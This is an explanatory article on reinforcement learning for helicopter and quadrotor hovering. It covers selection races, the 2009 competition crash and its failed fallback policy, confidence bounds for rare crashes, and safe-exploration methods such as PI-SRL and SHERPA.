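Every policy starts in an undecided pool. The program flies each undecided policy once more and calculates a confidence interval, a range that should contain its true average score. If the bottom of a policy's interval is above the top of at least 30 others, the policy is almost certainly among the best 20, and the program selects it. If the top of its interval is below the bottom of at least 20 others, the program discards it. Selected and discarded policies are not flown again. The race ends when the program has selected 20 policies or has flown every undecided policy ten times. If it has selected fewer than 20 parents by then, it fills the remaining places with the undecided policies that have the best averages.

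### Why the standard confidence interval failed

The race saves flights only if the intervals become narrow enough to separate the policies. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel could use the Hoeffding bound, which requires no knowledge of how the scores are distributed except for their lowest and highest possible values. After t flights, the true average lies within

c = R × √( ln(2 / (1 − δ)) / (2t) )

of the measured average with probability δ, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores.

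For the helicopter, a perfect flight scores zero and an immediate crash costs about 10 million points, so R is about 10 million. With ten flights and 95% confidence,

c = 10,000,000 × √( ln(40) / 20 ) ≈ 4.3 million

If a policy loses 300 points in each of ten flights, the Hoeffding bound places its true average within 4.3 million points of that figure. Two policies' intervals can avoid overlapping only if their averages differ by more than 8.6 million points, as they might if one policy never crashed and the other crashed immediately on nearly every helicopter. Useful differences between good policies are a few hundred points or less. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 100 points would take about 18 billion flights per policy, or 350,000 years of simulated flying.

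Heidrich-Meisner and Igel also widen the intervals to allow for the many comparisons in a race. With 50 policies and ten flights each, the interval grows to about plus or minus 7 million. Any two policies' intervals would then always overlap, because their averages can't differ by more than 10 million. The same paper offers the empirical Bernstein bound, which is narrower when a policy's scores vary little. But this bound has a term proportional to R / t, which alone comes to about 12 million after ten flights, even if every flight gets the same score.

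Koppejan and Whiteson therefore used intervals that assume normally distributed scores. The width of these intervals depends on how much the measured scores vary, and no longer on the worst possible score. If ten flights have a standard deviation of 200 points, the standard error is 200 / √10, or 63, and the 95% interval is about plus or minus 124 points, which is narrow enough to distinguish between good policies.

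The drawback is a weaker guarantee about rare crashes. A policy that crashes on 1% of helicopters has a 90% chance of surviving ten flights. If it does, its interval might be only a few hundred points wide, even though crashing immediately on that 1% would raise its true average loss by 100,000 points per flight. Koppejan and Whiteson acknowledge that the scores may not be normally distributed but found that the intervals worked well in practice.

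Koppejan and Whiteson also had to recalculate both limits of a policy's interval after every flight. The original race keeps the narrowest limits found so far, so new data can tighten an interval but never widen it. Suppose a policy loses 300 and 320 points in its first two flights, which gives a 90% interval from a loss of about 294 to a loss of about 326. If it then crashes and loses 5 million, its average loss jumps to almost 1.7 million, but the old interval stays because the new one is wider. The program could then select the policy without accounting for the crash.

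*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* later used races that instead compare flights only in pairs, recording which of the two was better, so the size of a crash penalty does not affect the width of the intervals. In helicopter hovering, however, this would discard important information about how severe a crash is. A policy that hovers slightly better than its rival in 99 flights and crashes in the hundredth would win nearly every comparison but have a far worse total score.

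### Did the races help?

At σ = 0.3, Koppejan and Whiteson found better generic policies, and found them faster, by using selection races than by flying each policy five times. This was true at every confidence level they tried, with 24 runs at each, and the differences were highly significant.

In 100 runs per method, the incremental model-based agent collected its first data with a policy from one of three sources: evolution on the standard helicopter alone, evolution with five flights per policy, or selection races. The last two methods searched for generic policies over varied helicopters, and both used 500,000 simulated flights.

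The policies evolved on the standard helicopter often crashed on the others. Flying each policy five times brought only a small improvement, which was not statistically significant. Agents that used policies from the selection races lost significantly fewer points than those that used policies evolved on the standard helicopter (p = 0.04). Their advantage over agents that used policies from the five-flight method was less certain (p = 0.07), because a few crashes made the scores vary widely. The evidence that races speed up the search is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve the complete agent.

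## Why did the crash safeguard fail in the 2009 competition?

Koppejan and Whiteson entered the 2009 competition with an agent that watched for signs of a crash and could switch to a policy they considered safe. It had the best score in 19 of the 20 test runs. In the last run, it detected the danger and switched policies but crashed anyway, and it lost first place as a result.

### The 2008 methods in a changing wind

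The 2009 wind swung back and forth during the flight, often several times a second. Before the competition, Koppejan and Whiteson tested each of their two earlier methods in 80 runs, eight for each of the ten training winds.

The model-free method tries out specialized policies and keeps the best. To make the test fair, the agent left out the policy evolved for the wind it was flying in. Trying the other nine led to a crash in about 10% of runs. In runs without a crash, the method lost only 216 points per flight, or 216,000 over 1,000 flights. But an early crash loses about 10.5 million points, so a 10% chance of one adds about a million points to the average loss per run, nearly five times the loss in a run without a crash.

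The incremental model-based method never crashed in its 80 runs, but it lost 448 points per flight. Its model treats wind as a constant push, so evolution optimized policies for the wrong kind of wind. The organizers kept the new wind secret, so Koppejan and Whiteson could only guess at a better model. They tried several, including one with a steady vertical wind, but none beat the old one. Even so, the method lost only about a third as many points per run (448,000) as the model-free method did with crashes included.

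### Five trial flights

For the competition they combined the two methods. In each new wind, the hybrid agent did the following:

1. Fly two specialized policies for one episode each.
2. Fit a model to the data from both flights.
3. Evolve three policies in that model, in three separate runs of evolution.
4. Fly each of these three policies for one episode.
5. Use whichever of the five policies scored best for the rest of the run.

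Koppejan and Whiteson picked the two specialized policies because neither had crashed in any of the other training winds. They evolved three policies from the model because evolution in a poor model is unreliable. If each attempt has an even chance of producing a good policy, three attempts will produce at least one 87.5% of the time.

Three of the five trial flights are risky because they use policies that have never flown outside the learned model. In informal experiments before the competition, Koppejan and Whiteson found that policies from the model crashed about 0.5% of the time. If that means 0.5% of runs, the chance of at least one crash in 20 runs is almost 10%. They added a safeguard because of this risk.

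### The alarm and the switch

The agent checked the helicopter's position, velocity and angular velocity along every axis ten times a second. If any value fell outside −0.5 to 0.5, the agent switched to the generic policy. After the flight, it discarded the policy that had triggered the switch and evolved a replacement in the model.

| Quantity | Alarm | Crash limit |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.5 m | 20 m |
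| Velocity | 0.5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Angular velocity | 0.5 rad/s | 4π (about 12.6) rad/s |
| Orientation | Not checked | 30 degrees |

These alarm limits are strict, but a good policy should rarely reach them. A policy that loses 216 points per flight loses 0.036 per step, and even if a single state variable caused all of that loss, its value would typically be about 0.19. Leaving out orientation is probably not a serious gap, because a tilted helicopter soon picks up speed. At a tilt of ten degrees, it accelerates from rest to 0.5 m/s in about 0.3 seconds.

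Koppejan and Whiteson tested the hybrid agent in another 80 runs in the training winds. In one run, a policy from the model was heading for a crash, and switching to the generic policy saved the helicopter. The hybrid agent scored better than both older methods, although its advantage over the incremental model-based method was uncertain (p = 0.08).

### The twentieth run

Three entries completed the 2009 test runs. One lost several orders of magnitude more points than the hybrid agent. The hybrid agent's closest rival, an updated version of Martín H. and de Lope's agent from Madrid, lost 85% more points than it did over the first 19 runs.

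The hybrid agent crashed in the third flight of the twentieth run, when it tried its first policy from the model in that wind. The helicopter entered a dangerous state, and the generic policy took over but could not steady it.

If the hybrid agent had been losing 300 points per flight, its lead before the crash was 0.85 × 300 × 19,000, or about 4.8 million points. Even a crash halfway through a flight loses more points than that, so one crash in 20,000 flights was enough to put the agent second.

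### A safe policy that could not rescue the helicopter

After the competition, Koppejan and Whiteson examined the runs that ended in crashes. They concluded that the alarm worked reliably and had gone off well before the crashes, so the generic policy was the likely cause. That policy was not specialized for any wind, but they had evolved it to score well in still air, and they suspected that this had made it less robust.

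The generic policy does not crash when it flies a whole episode by itself. But every episode starts with the helicopter at rest on the target, so these flights mainly test whether a policy can avoid dangerous states. A fallback controller takes over a helicopter that is already drifting, tilting or turning, perhaps in a state the controller would never have reached on its own.

Tuning a policy for accuracy could make recovery harder, as the baseline policy's formula for the forward-backward cyclic illustrates. If a helicopter is 2 metres ahead of the target and still moving away at 1 m/s, the baseline policy aims for a backward lean of about 10 degrees. A linear policy that responded five times as strongly to position and speed would hover more precisely near the target, but here it would aim for 52 degrees, and the helicopter would crash when its lean reached 30 degrees. The generic policy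 may have failed in some other way.

Koppejan and Whiteson had chosen the generic policy as the fallback because it hovered better than the baseline policy and seemed just as safe in the training winds. To test their diagnosis, they replaced the generic policy with the baseline policy. The agent then completed 300 runs across 100 test winds without crashing. Its total score was roughly the same as the Madrid agent's.

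Switching to the baseline policy makes the helicopter hover poorly when the alarm goes off but the generic policy would have coped. If the baseline policy loses about 78,000 points per flight, like the safe teacher in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, replacing a good policy with it for a whole flight saves more points than it loses overall as long as at least one switch in about 130 prevents an early crash.

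### Was the crash bad luck?

Koppejan and Whiteson also ran the original hybrid agent again and report that it crashed in 1% of runs, against 2.67% for the model-free method. At a crash rate of 1%, the chance of at least one crash in 20 runs is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

so they call the hybrid agent moderately unlucky.

The crash rates of 1% and 2.67% do not fit the 60 runs per method that Koppejan and Whiteson report, three in each of the 20 competition winds. One crash in 60 runs is 1.67% and two are 3.33%, so neither rate is possible. Both fit 300 runs exactly, as three crashes and eight. Their comparison of the two fallback controllers' total scores also suggests 300 runs. They used a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, and got p = 0.085. If the only difference between two sets of 300 runs were three crashes in one set, each changing the score by the same amount, a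 t-test would give about 0.083. The crash rates therefore probably come from three runs in each of the 100 test winds, like the 300 runs with the baseline policy.

Three crashes in 300 runs are too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the chance of at least one crash in a 20-run competition could be between 4% and 44%.

Someone who cared only about the average score might accept a crash rate of 1%. One early crash in 100 runs adds about 105 points to the average loss per flight. If the hybrid agent lost 300 points per flight apart from crashes, and the Madrid agent 85% more, the hybrid agent would lose 255 fewer points per flight by hovering better. Its average would be better even with crashes included, but it would crash in almost one competition in five. Koppejan and Whiteson suggest that competition agents should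 take risk into account, because a steadier agent with a worse average can have a better chance of winning.

However, they also report that the hybrid agent's average in the later runs was worse than the Madrid agent's in the competition. Given the figures above, the hybrid agent would have had to lose more than 450 points per flight in the later runs even without crashes. It may have met harder winds and relied on its fallback more often, but the reported results don't show whether it did.

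### What no crashes in 300 runs can prove

The usual margin of error for a percentage is useless when there are no crashes, because the formula gives a margin of exactly zero. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) reject such approximations for rare failures and instead use an exact calculation in *CORE-RL*, a method for testing RL policies whose inner workings are hidden.

For zero crashes this calculation is short. If an agent crashes in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

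(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is 0.99%. If the true crash rate were any higher, 300 runs without a crash would happen less than one time in 20. For large n, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster themselves.

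The hybrid agent with the baseline policy as its fallback could therefore still crash in almost 1% of runs, the same rate that Koppejan and Whiteson measured for the original. To compare the two fallbacks directly, suppose that the choice between them makes no difference. Each of the three crashes was then equally likely to occur in either set of 300 runs. The chance that all three occur in the same set is

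2 × (1/2)³ = 25%

which is far from statistically significant. This is a better guide than the t-test's 0.085, because a t-test assumes that the averages vary roughly according to a normal distribution, and here three enormous losses determine the result.

The experiment was also too small to settle the question. With 300 runs each, if one agent never crashes, the other must crash at least six times for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Even if the original agent crashes in 1% of runs and the new one never does, the difference would be significant only about 8% of the time. About 800 runs each would raise that chance to 80%. The evidence against the model-free method is much stronger, since eight crashes against none would occur less than 1% of the time if the methods were equally safe.

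### Three runs in the same wind

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. To ensure this, GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new disturbances for every test episode. Koppejan and Whiteson's 300 runs used 100 winds, with three runs in each, so if a wind is dangerous for an agent, all three runs in it may end in a crash.

Repeated trials under the same conditions often end the same way. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, includes tests that put a fresh agent in the same situation a second time. The two attempts had the same outcome in 54 of 60 pairs with one model and in 52 of 72 with another. When comparing models, *LEAF* treats the three versions of each task as a group rather than as separate pieces of evidence.

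If the three runs in each wind always had the same outcome, the 300 runs would provide only as much evidence as 100 independent runs, and the upper bound would be three times as high. Counting flights instead of runs would be a much worse mistake, because after its five trial flights the agent mostly repeats one policy in one wind, so most of the later flights add little new information. If each run had the usual 1,000 flights, treating all 300,000 crash-free flights as independent would make the upper bound too low, at one crash per 100,000 flights.

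The same formula shows how little the other crash-free records prove:

| Record without a crash | Number counted | 95% upper bound on the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid agent with the generic policy as fallback, before the competition | 10 winds | 26% |
| Madrid agent in the competition | 20 winds | 14% |
| Hybrid agent with the baseline policy as fallback | 100 winds | 3% |
| The same, if all runs were independent | 300 runs | 1% |

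The first row helps explain the original mistake, because ten training winds were too few to show that the fallback was safe. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent runs without a crash, or 500,000 hours of simulated flight. Some later designs try to avoid so much testing by proving in advance that the fallback can recover.

The Madrid agent's record could also owe a lot to luck. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives 13.9% as the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 20 trials without a failure. Koppejan and Whiteson think it unlikely that the winner was merely lucky, since it did not crash even in the wind that made their own agent crash. But a wind that is dangerous for one controller can be harmless for another.

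In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, the Madrid team's evolutionary method crashed the helicopter only early in learning. The agent that won the competition had been trained beforehand, so it may have crashed only before the scored flights began.

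## Can an agent improve its hovering without crashing while it learns?

Before the competition, a team could let its agent crash in the simulator as often as it liked. García and Fernández (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that on a real helicopter, the first crash would probably end the learning.

Safe learning requires the aircraft to avoid crashing on every flight during training, as well as after it. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, which deals with a robot arm, states this requirement as a limit on expected damage that must hold at every step of learning, "not just at convergence".

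Much current flight research aims for a safe final policy. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave a quadrotor a filter that corrects commands that could cause a collision, but the filter works only after training. Learning in simulation is often the only practical choice anyway. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) trained a drone controller for 130 million steps, which would take 150 days of continuous flying at the benchmark's ten commands a second.

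But García and Fernández note that some tasks have no simulator, and that a policy learned in simulation can perform much worse on the real machine. The agent then has to keep learning in flight.

### Copying a safe teacher

The same two researchers had earlier developed PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), described in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first copies a teacher, a controller that flies safely but hovers poorly, and then tries to improve on the copy.

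The copy is a library of cases. Each case contains a state, the action to take there, and an estimate V of the total reward that will follow. To choose an action in state s, the agent looks for the case whose state sᵢ is nearest, using the ordinary straight-line distance over all twelve numbers:

d(s, sᵢ) = √( (s₁ − sᵢ₁)² + … + (s₁₂ − sᵢ₁₂)² )

If the nearest case is within a threshold θ, the state counts as known, and the agent takes the action stored in that case. Otherwise the state is unknown, so the teacher chooses the action, and the agent adds the state and action to the library. The researchers set θ to the average distance between consecutive states while the teacher flies, which was 0.3 for the helicopter. They limited the library to 49,735 cases and removed the least-used ones when it was full.

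An agent that always copied the nearest of 600,000 state-action pairs, recorded over 100 of the teacher's flights, kept crashing. A slightly wrong action takes the helicopter slightly off the teacher's usual path, where the nearest recorded action fits less well, and the errors build up. PI-SRL probably avoids this because the agent does the flying while it builds the library, so the teacher supplies the right actions for the new states that the agent's mistakes lead it into. PI-SRL's finished copy of the teacher lost about 85,000 points per flight, slightly more than the teacher's 78,000, and did not crash.

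### Improving the copy with small random changes

Before changing anything, the agent flies the copy and estimates V for each case by averaging the rewards that followed. It then repeats these steps:

1. In a known state, take the action from the nearest case and add a random number to it, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. In an unknown state, let the teacher fly until the helicopter is back in a known state.
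3. After the flight, compare its total reward with that of the best flight so far. If it is more than 5% worse, learn nothing from it.
4. If the flight was good enough, calculate δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) for each known state s, where r is the reward for that step and s′ is the next state. If δ is positive, replace the old action with the changed one and raise V(s) by a fraction of δ.
5. Add the unknown states to the library, with the actions the teacher took there.

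Suppose V(s) is −500, the step loses 2 points, and the next state's value is −490. With γ = 1, δ is −2 − 490 + 500 = 8. A positive δ means the step went better than expected, so the agent keeps the new action.

The researchers call σ the risk parameter. Their "high" setting for the helicopter was 0.009, on controls that run from −1 to 1, and their "medium" setting was a tenth of that. By Clement's figure for the strength of the collective, a typical change at the high setting alters the vertical speed by about 4 centimetres per second over one command. Such small changes can still add up to a very different policy, because each accepted action becomes the starting point for the next change.

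An action can also look good by luck, for example because a gust died down. The researchers describe their update as risk-seeking, since it learns only from steps that turn out better than expected. V(s) never decreases in a known state, so the agent cannot directly correct an estimate that a lucky step has raised.

The 5% rule keeps bad flights from making the library worse. But it also means the agent learns nothing from a crash, and the action that caused the crash stays in the library.

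### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

PI-SRL treats any state far from its experience as risky. The distance threshold θ comes from the teacher's flights, so the same rule also worked for parking a car and for a business simulation. For Koppejan and Whiteson's alarm, a designer had to set the limits using knowledge of helicopters.

The rule assumes that similar states call for similar actions and that similar actions have similar effects. It can fail if a known state is close to a crash. For example, if the program uses the state's raw numbers, tilting a level helicopter by 30 degrees, the crash limit, changes one quaternion entry from 0 to about 0.26. That is less than θ, so a change in tilt alone would never make a state unknown. In practice, a tilting helicopter also turns and gains speed, and those numbers change much more. The researchers suggest adding a way to detect known states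 that can lead directly to a crash.

### Learning the risk from crashes

The researchers compared PI-SRL with two other methods. One was the Madrid team's evolutionary method, which makes only tiny changes to policies that already fly. The other was risk-sensitive RL, a method by Geibel and Wysotzki that estimates the probability ρ(s) of eventually crashing from state s. It chooses actions according to

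V_ξ(s) = ξV(s) − ρ(s)

The number ξ sets how much reward matters relative to safety. Suppose one action has an expected loss of 10 points and a 2% chance of a crash, and another has an expected loss of 12 points and no chance of a crash. With ξ = 0.001, their scores are −0.03 and −0.012, so the agent takes the safer action. With ξ = 0.1, the scores are −1.02 and −1.2, so it takes the riskier one.

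To estimate ρ, the agent has to crash repeatedly. In the hovering test, with ξ at 0 or 0.01, it took about 3,000 flights to learn which situations were dangerous, and crashes became much rarer only after that. With ξ = 0.4, it hovered better but crashed more. At every setting of ξ, it crashed more and scored worse than PI-SRL did at its high-risk setting, although both started from the same safe copy of the teacher. Geibel and Wysotzki designed their method for a limited list of actions, and the PI-SRL researchers adapted it to continuous controls, so a different adaptation might have done better.

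### The hovering results

Each method ran for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over ten repetitions. The table shows the totals divided by 5,000. The last column gives the steady position error along all three axes that would produce the same loss.

| Method | Total reward | Average per flight | Crashes | Equivalent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary method | −71.3 million | −14,260 | Significantly more than PI-SRL | 0.9 m |
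| PI-SRL, high risk (σ = 0.009) | −75.7 million | −15,140 | Few | 0.9 m |
| PI-SRL, medium risk (σ = 0.0009) | −180.1 million | −36,020 | None | 1.4 m |
| Teacher alone (calculated) | −390.2 million | −78,036 | None | 2.1 m |

At medium risk, the agent lost less than half as many points per flight as its teacher and never crashed. Raising σ to the high setting halved the loss again but led to a few crashes. Raising it further led to more crashes without improving the score. Someone who can easily replace the aircraft might choose high risk, but someone with only one helicopter would have to accept the poorer hovering at medium risk.

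Even the crash-free record is limited evidence. Ten repetitions without a crash show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a crash in another 5,000 flights is below 26%, by the calculation used earlier for the competition records. 5,000 flights is five times as many as the competition allowed in each wind, and would take almost 35 days in the air.

PI-SRL's crashes came later in learning than the evolutionary method's. A long record of safe flights at the start is therefore weak evidence of how safe PI-SRL will be once the agent has moved further from the teacher's behaviour.

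### How much did a crash cost in this experiment?

The evolutionary method had the best total despite crashing more, which would be surprising under the competition's rules. Under those rules, an agent that crashes early loses about 10.5 million points, more than twice the 4.4 million-point gap between the evolutionary method and PI-SRL at high risk.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the penalty was much smaller. One policy crashed in nearly every flight but lost only 108,548 points on average. Under the competition's penalty, a loss that small would mean that the crashes came, on average, in about the last six seconds of a ten-minute flight. A policy that crashes so often would almost certainly crash sooner, so the researchers probably used a different penalty or left it out of these scores.

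If so, the ranking could change under the competition's rules. One extra early crash would drop the evolutionary method below PI-SRL's high-risk setting. PI-SRL's high-risk and medium-risk settings are 104 million points apart, so about ten early crashes in 5,000 flights would cancel the benefit of the higher-risk setting.

The scores are also far worse than those in Koppejan and Whiteson's work, where evolved policies lost about 216 points per flight in crash-free runs of the 2009 task, equivalent to an error of about 11 centimetres on each axis. Crashes can't explain the difference, because even a crash-free policy that the PI-SRL paper calls near-optimal lost 13,940 points per flight. Choosing actions from a library may make PI-SRL's control coarse, but the evolutionary method used neural networks and did about as badly in the same test. The winds, the software or the reward calculation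 may have differed, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell. The scores can therefore be used to compare methods within this experiment, but not to rank PI-SRL against Koppejan and Whiteson's agents.

### Starting from a bad policy

All of these runs began with a safe copy of the teacher. The researchers also tried the improvement stage at high risk with three other starting policies:

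| Starting policy | Loss per flight at the start | Result of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, no crashes | 13,940 | Slight improvement |
| Poor, occasional crashes | 91,724 | Near-optimal hovering, but more crashes on the way |
| Very poor, crashes in nearly every flight | 108,548 | Some improvement, many crashes, then stuck at a poor level |

The two bad policies crashed most at the beginning, when they often flew close to the limits. As the policies improved, the states in the library moved towards the target and away from danger.

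Hovering is a favourable task because the best place for the helicopter is the middle of the permitted region, so better flying is usually also safer. The agent also became safer as it learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. In high-risk runs, its failure rate fell from about 3% (126 failures in the first 4,000 trials) to about 1.5% (117 in the next 8,000).

In the parking task, however, the shortest route into the garage passed close to an obstacle. The agent had to move closer to the obstacle to improve, and at high risk it averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 trials. An aircraft that learns to fly low or to race between obstacles would probably have the same problem.

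### Zero exploration is not zero risk

With σ = 0 the agent adds no random changes, so it seems nothing should go wrong. The researchers tested this in the parking task by setting σ to zero and making the steering less reliable. They raised the standard deviation of the random steering errors to 0.3, from 0.1 when the agent had copied its teacher.

With these larger steering errors, the car kept hitting the wall, although the same library had produced no collisions under the milder errors, even with a little exploration. The larger errors pushed the car into states that the library did not cover. The teacher took over in those states, and when a trial went well, the agent stored the teacher's actions as new cases. Its driving improved a little but could not improve much, because with σ = 0 the actions already in the library never change. With still larger steering errors, every trial ended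 in a collision.

So σ measures only the risk that the agent adds by experimenting. Wind or an unreliable control can cause a crash even without experiments. For a helicopter, a library built in calm air would give little assurance in a strong wind.

### Asking for help earlier

PI-SRL hands control to the teacher only after the helicopter has entered an unknown state. A similar handover had failed to save Koppejan and Whiteson's helicopter in 2009. García and Fernández later criticized this part of PI-SRL, arguing that by the time the teacher takes over, it may only be able to postpone the crash.

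Their newer algorithm, PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning), makes the handover gradual. The probability that the teacher chooses the action rises with the distance to the nearest case. Under the old rule, with θ at 0.3, the teacher never acts at a distance of 0.29 and always acts at 0.31. Under the new rule, it might choose half of the actions at some shorter distance, while the helicopter is still easy to recover. The new algorithm also needs no separate copying stage. Its library starts empty, so the teacher does all the flying at first and gradually less as the library grows.

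García and Fernández report that this method avoided all crashes in the hovering task without reducing final performance. The method assumes that the teacher's actions are safe, or at least safer than random ones, so it would not help much if the teacher could not handle the wind.

*Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) uses a range of predictions instead of a teacher. The agent needs only estimated limits on how the aircraft will respond, not an exact model. For example, if a quadrotor is sinking at 2 m/s and can slow down by somewhere between 2 and 4 m/s² at full thrust, it needs between half a metre and one metre to stop, so a cautious agent has to allow for the full metre.

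Their algorithm, SHERPA, uses such estimates to find backups, which are temporary safety functions that protect the agent while it explores. It also assumes that the agent can sense a fatal state a short distance ahead. In a simplified simulation of a quadrotor, SHERPA avoided the dangerous states. For more complex dynamics, Mannucci and colleagues developed OptiSHERPA, which adds numerical measures of safety, and tested it on altitude control of a simulated aircraft. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control*, a master's thesis from Delft, later added a safety layer to the fast online method that Helder and colleagues used for their helicopter.

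### Predicting violations on a one-axis helicopter

Researchers can study safe learning on machines much simpler than a free-flying helicopter. *Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Rehrl and Huber, 2026) uses a simulated laboratory helicopter that can only pitch up and down. The simulation probably models the Quanser Aero 2, which the same group used in *Comparison of Model Predictive Control and Proximal Policy Optimization*.

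*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems* (2026) describes that device as a seesaw with a rotor at each end. One control signal between −24 and 24 volts drives the rotors in opposite directions, and the manufacturer sets a pitch limit of 45 degrees either way. The pitch angle Θ follows the equation

J × Θ″ = (F₁ − F₂) × l − D × Θ′ − m × g × d × sin Θ

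Θ′ is the speed of rotation and Θ″ its rate of change. J is the device's resistance to being turned, F₁ and F₂ are the forces from the rotors, l is the length of the arm, and D is friction. The last term is gravity, which pulls the seesaw back to level. Gravity doesn't level a hovering helicopter, so the seesaw is much easier to control.

Schäfer and colleagues trained the controller with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common deep RL method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They built a physics model into the calculation that adjusts the network's weights. During training, the program simulates the near future under the current policy and penalizes any violation of a limit that it predicts. The usual method subtracts reward when the agent crosses a limit, so the agent has to cross it to learn.

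If the seesaw is at 40 degrees and turning at 30 degrees a second, for example, it will reach 55 degrees in half a second unless something slows it. By predicting half a second ahead, the program can detect the problem at 40 degrees, whereas an ordinary penalty would apply only once the pitch passed 45. Because the model is differentiable, the program can also calculate which changes to the weights would reduce the predicted violation, instead of finding them by trial and error.

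The method substantially reduced violations in simulation while the controller still followed its target reliably. Schäfer and colleagues present it as work in progress. Their penalty is soft, so the agent can still commit a violation if the reward is large enough, and a violation could go undetected if the physics model is wrong. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with penalties also failed to keep simulated quadrotors under a three-metre ceiling as they flew a loop.

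A physics model needs accurate constants, and measuring them requires moving the controls enough to learn something without damaging the machine. The Stanford team had a human pilot do this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems*, an agent learns to choose the test movements for the Aero 2. Its reward balances the quality of the resulting estimates against a penalty tied to the 45-degree limit. The researchers changed the simulated device's physical constants by up to 30% at the start of each episode, so the agent had to find movements that worked for a range of devices.

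In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), a quadcopter also learns during flight, but it learns only which of several controllers to use and never chooses raw commands. The designers certify each controller in advance, so every choice the quadcopter can try during training is safe, as long as the model used to certify the controllers is accurate.

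## What do learned controllers fly now, in simulation and on real aircraft?

Quadrotors have largely replaced helicopters in research on learned flight control. Like a helicopter, a quadrotor has only four controls, must tilt to move sideways, and drifts away if a small tilt goes uncorrected. But it is mechanically much simpler. Its propeller blades have a fixed angle, so a controller only has to set four motor speeds. Speeding up all four makes the aircraft climb, and speeding up the two on one side tilts it. Two propellers turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting effects cancel and the aircraft doesn't need a tail rotor or the permanent lean that comes with one.

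Quadrotors are also much cheaper to crash than helicopters. The Crazyflie, a common research quadrotor, weighs about 30 grams. Ng's group put the cost of its helicopter at about $70,000.

Fixed-wing aircraft have a different advantage because most of them are stable. Helder (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Helicopter Flight Control*, notes that an airliner can glide if it loses all its engines. A helicopter pilot has only seconds to begin autorotation, an unpowered descent in which the oncoming air keeps the rotor turning. A learning program in a stable aeroplane similarly has some time to make mistakes. Helder took a fast on-line method that had worked on a simulated business jet and tested whether it could also fly a full-size helicopter, a simulated Bo-105. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports field experiments in which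 a learned policy controlled the orientation of a real, small fixed-wing drone.

### What a current test contains

In 2008 every entrant faced the same task, but researchers now often build their own in a free simulator. Karasahin, Wu and Kocer (2025) built a hovering test in RotorPy for *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning*. Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) built theirs in Gym-PyBullet-Drones for *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*.

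| | Hovering task, 2008 | RotorPy test, 2025 | Gym-PyBullet-Drones test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | XCell Tempest helicopter | Crazyflie quadrotor | Crazyflie quadrotor |
| Commands | Four rotor controls | Four numbers | Four motor speeds |
| Disturbances | Random gusts and a hidden wind | Wind of 1.5 to 3 m/s | Sensor noise |
| Start of a test flight | At rest on the target | Up to 2 m away on each axis | Random |
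| Reward per step | Minus the squared errors | Minus distance, speed and control effort | Mostly positive, and larger near the target |
| How failure counts | A crash brings the worst possible reward for the rest of the flight | Share of test flights that reach the target | Crossing a limit ends the flight and its reward |

The meaning of a zero command makes the 2026 test easier to learn. A command a, between −1 and 1, sets each motor's speed to

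hover speed × (1 + a/2)

When an untrained network's outputs are near zero, the motors therefore produce roughly enough lift to support the aircraft's weight, whereas the simulated helicopter sinks when its controls are at zero. At the lowest and highest outputs, the motors turn at 0.5 and 1.5 times the hover speed. Thrust grows with the square of the speed, so total lift ranges from 0.25 to 2.25 times the weight.

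The two tests also treat crashes differently. In the 2026 test, a flight ends if the drone sinks below 10 centimetres, strays about 3 metres from its target, or moves or turns too fast. The test doesn't need a large crash penalty, because a drone earns reward for as long as it stays in the air, up to 0.8 per step with the standard settings. A drone that crashes immediately loses roughly the reward of one flight, so an agent that crashes once in 1,000 flights loses only about 0.1% of its total. Under the 2008 rules, the penalty for an immediate crash was as large as the combined score of 35,000 good flights. The newer reward makes learning easier, but rare crashes barely change the total, so researchers who care about them have to count them separately.

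Both of the newer tests score only the finished policy, so crashes during training don't affect the result. Karasahin and colleagues also tested their agents in a wind of 3 m/s, a speed already used in training. The 2008 organizers hid the test winds to prevent this overlap.

### How researchers train a policy

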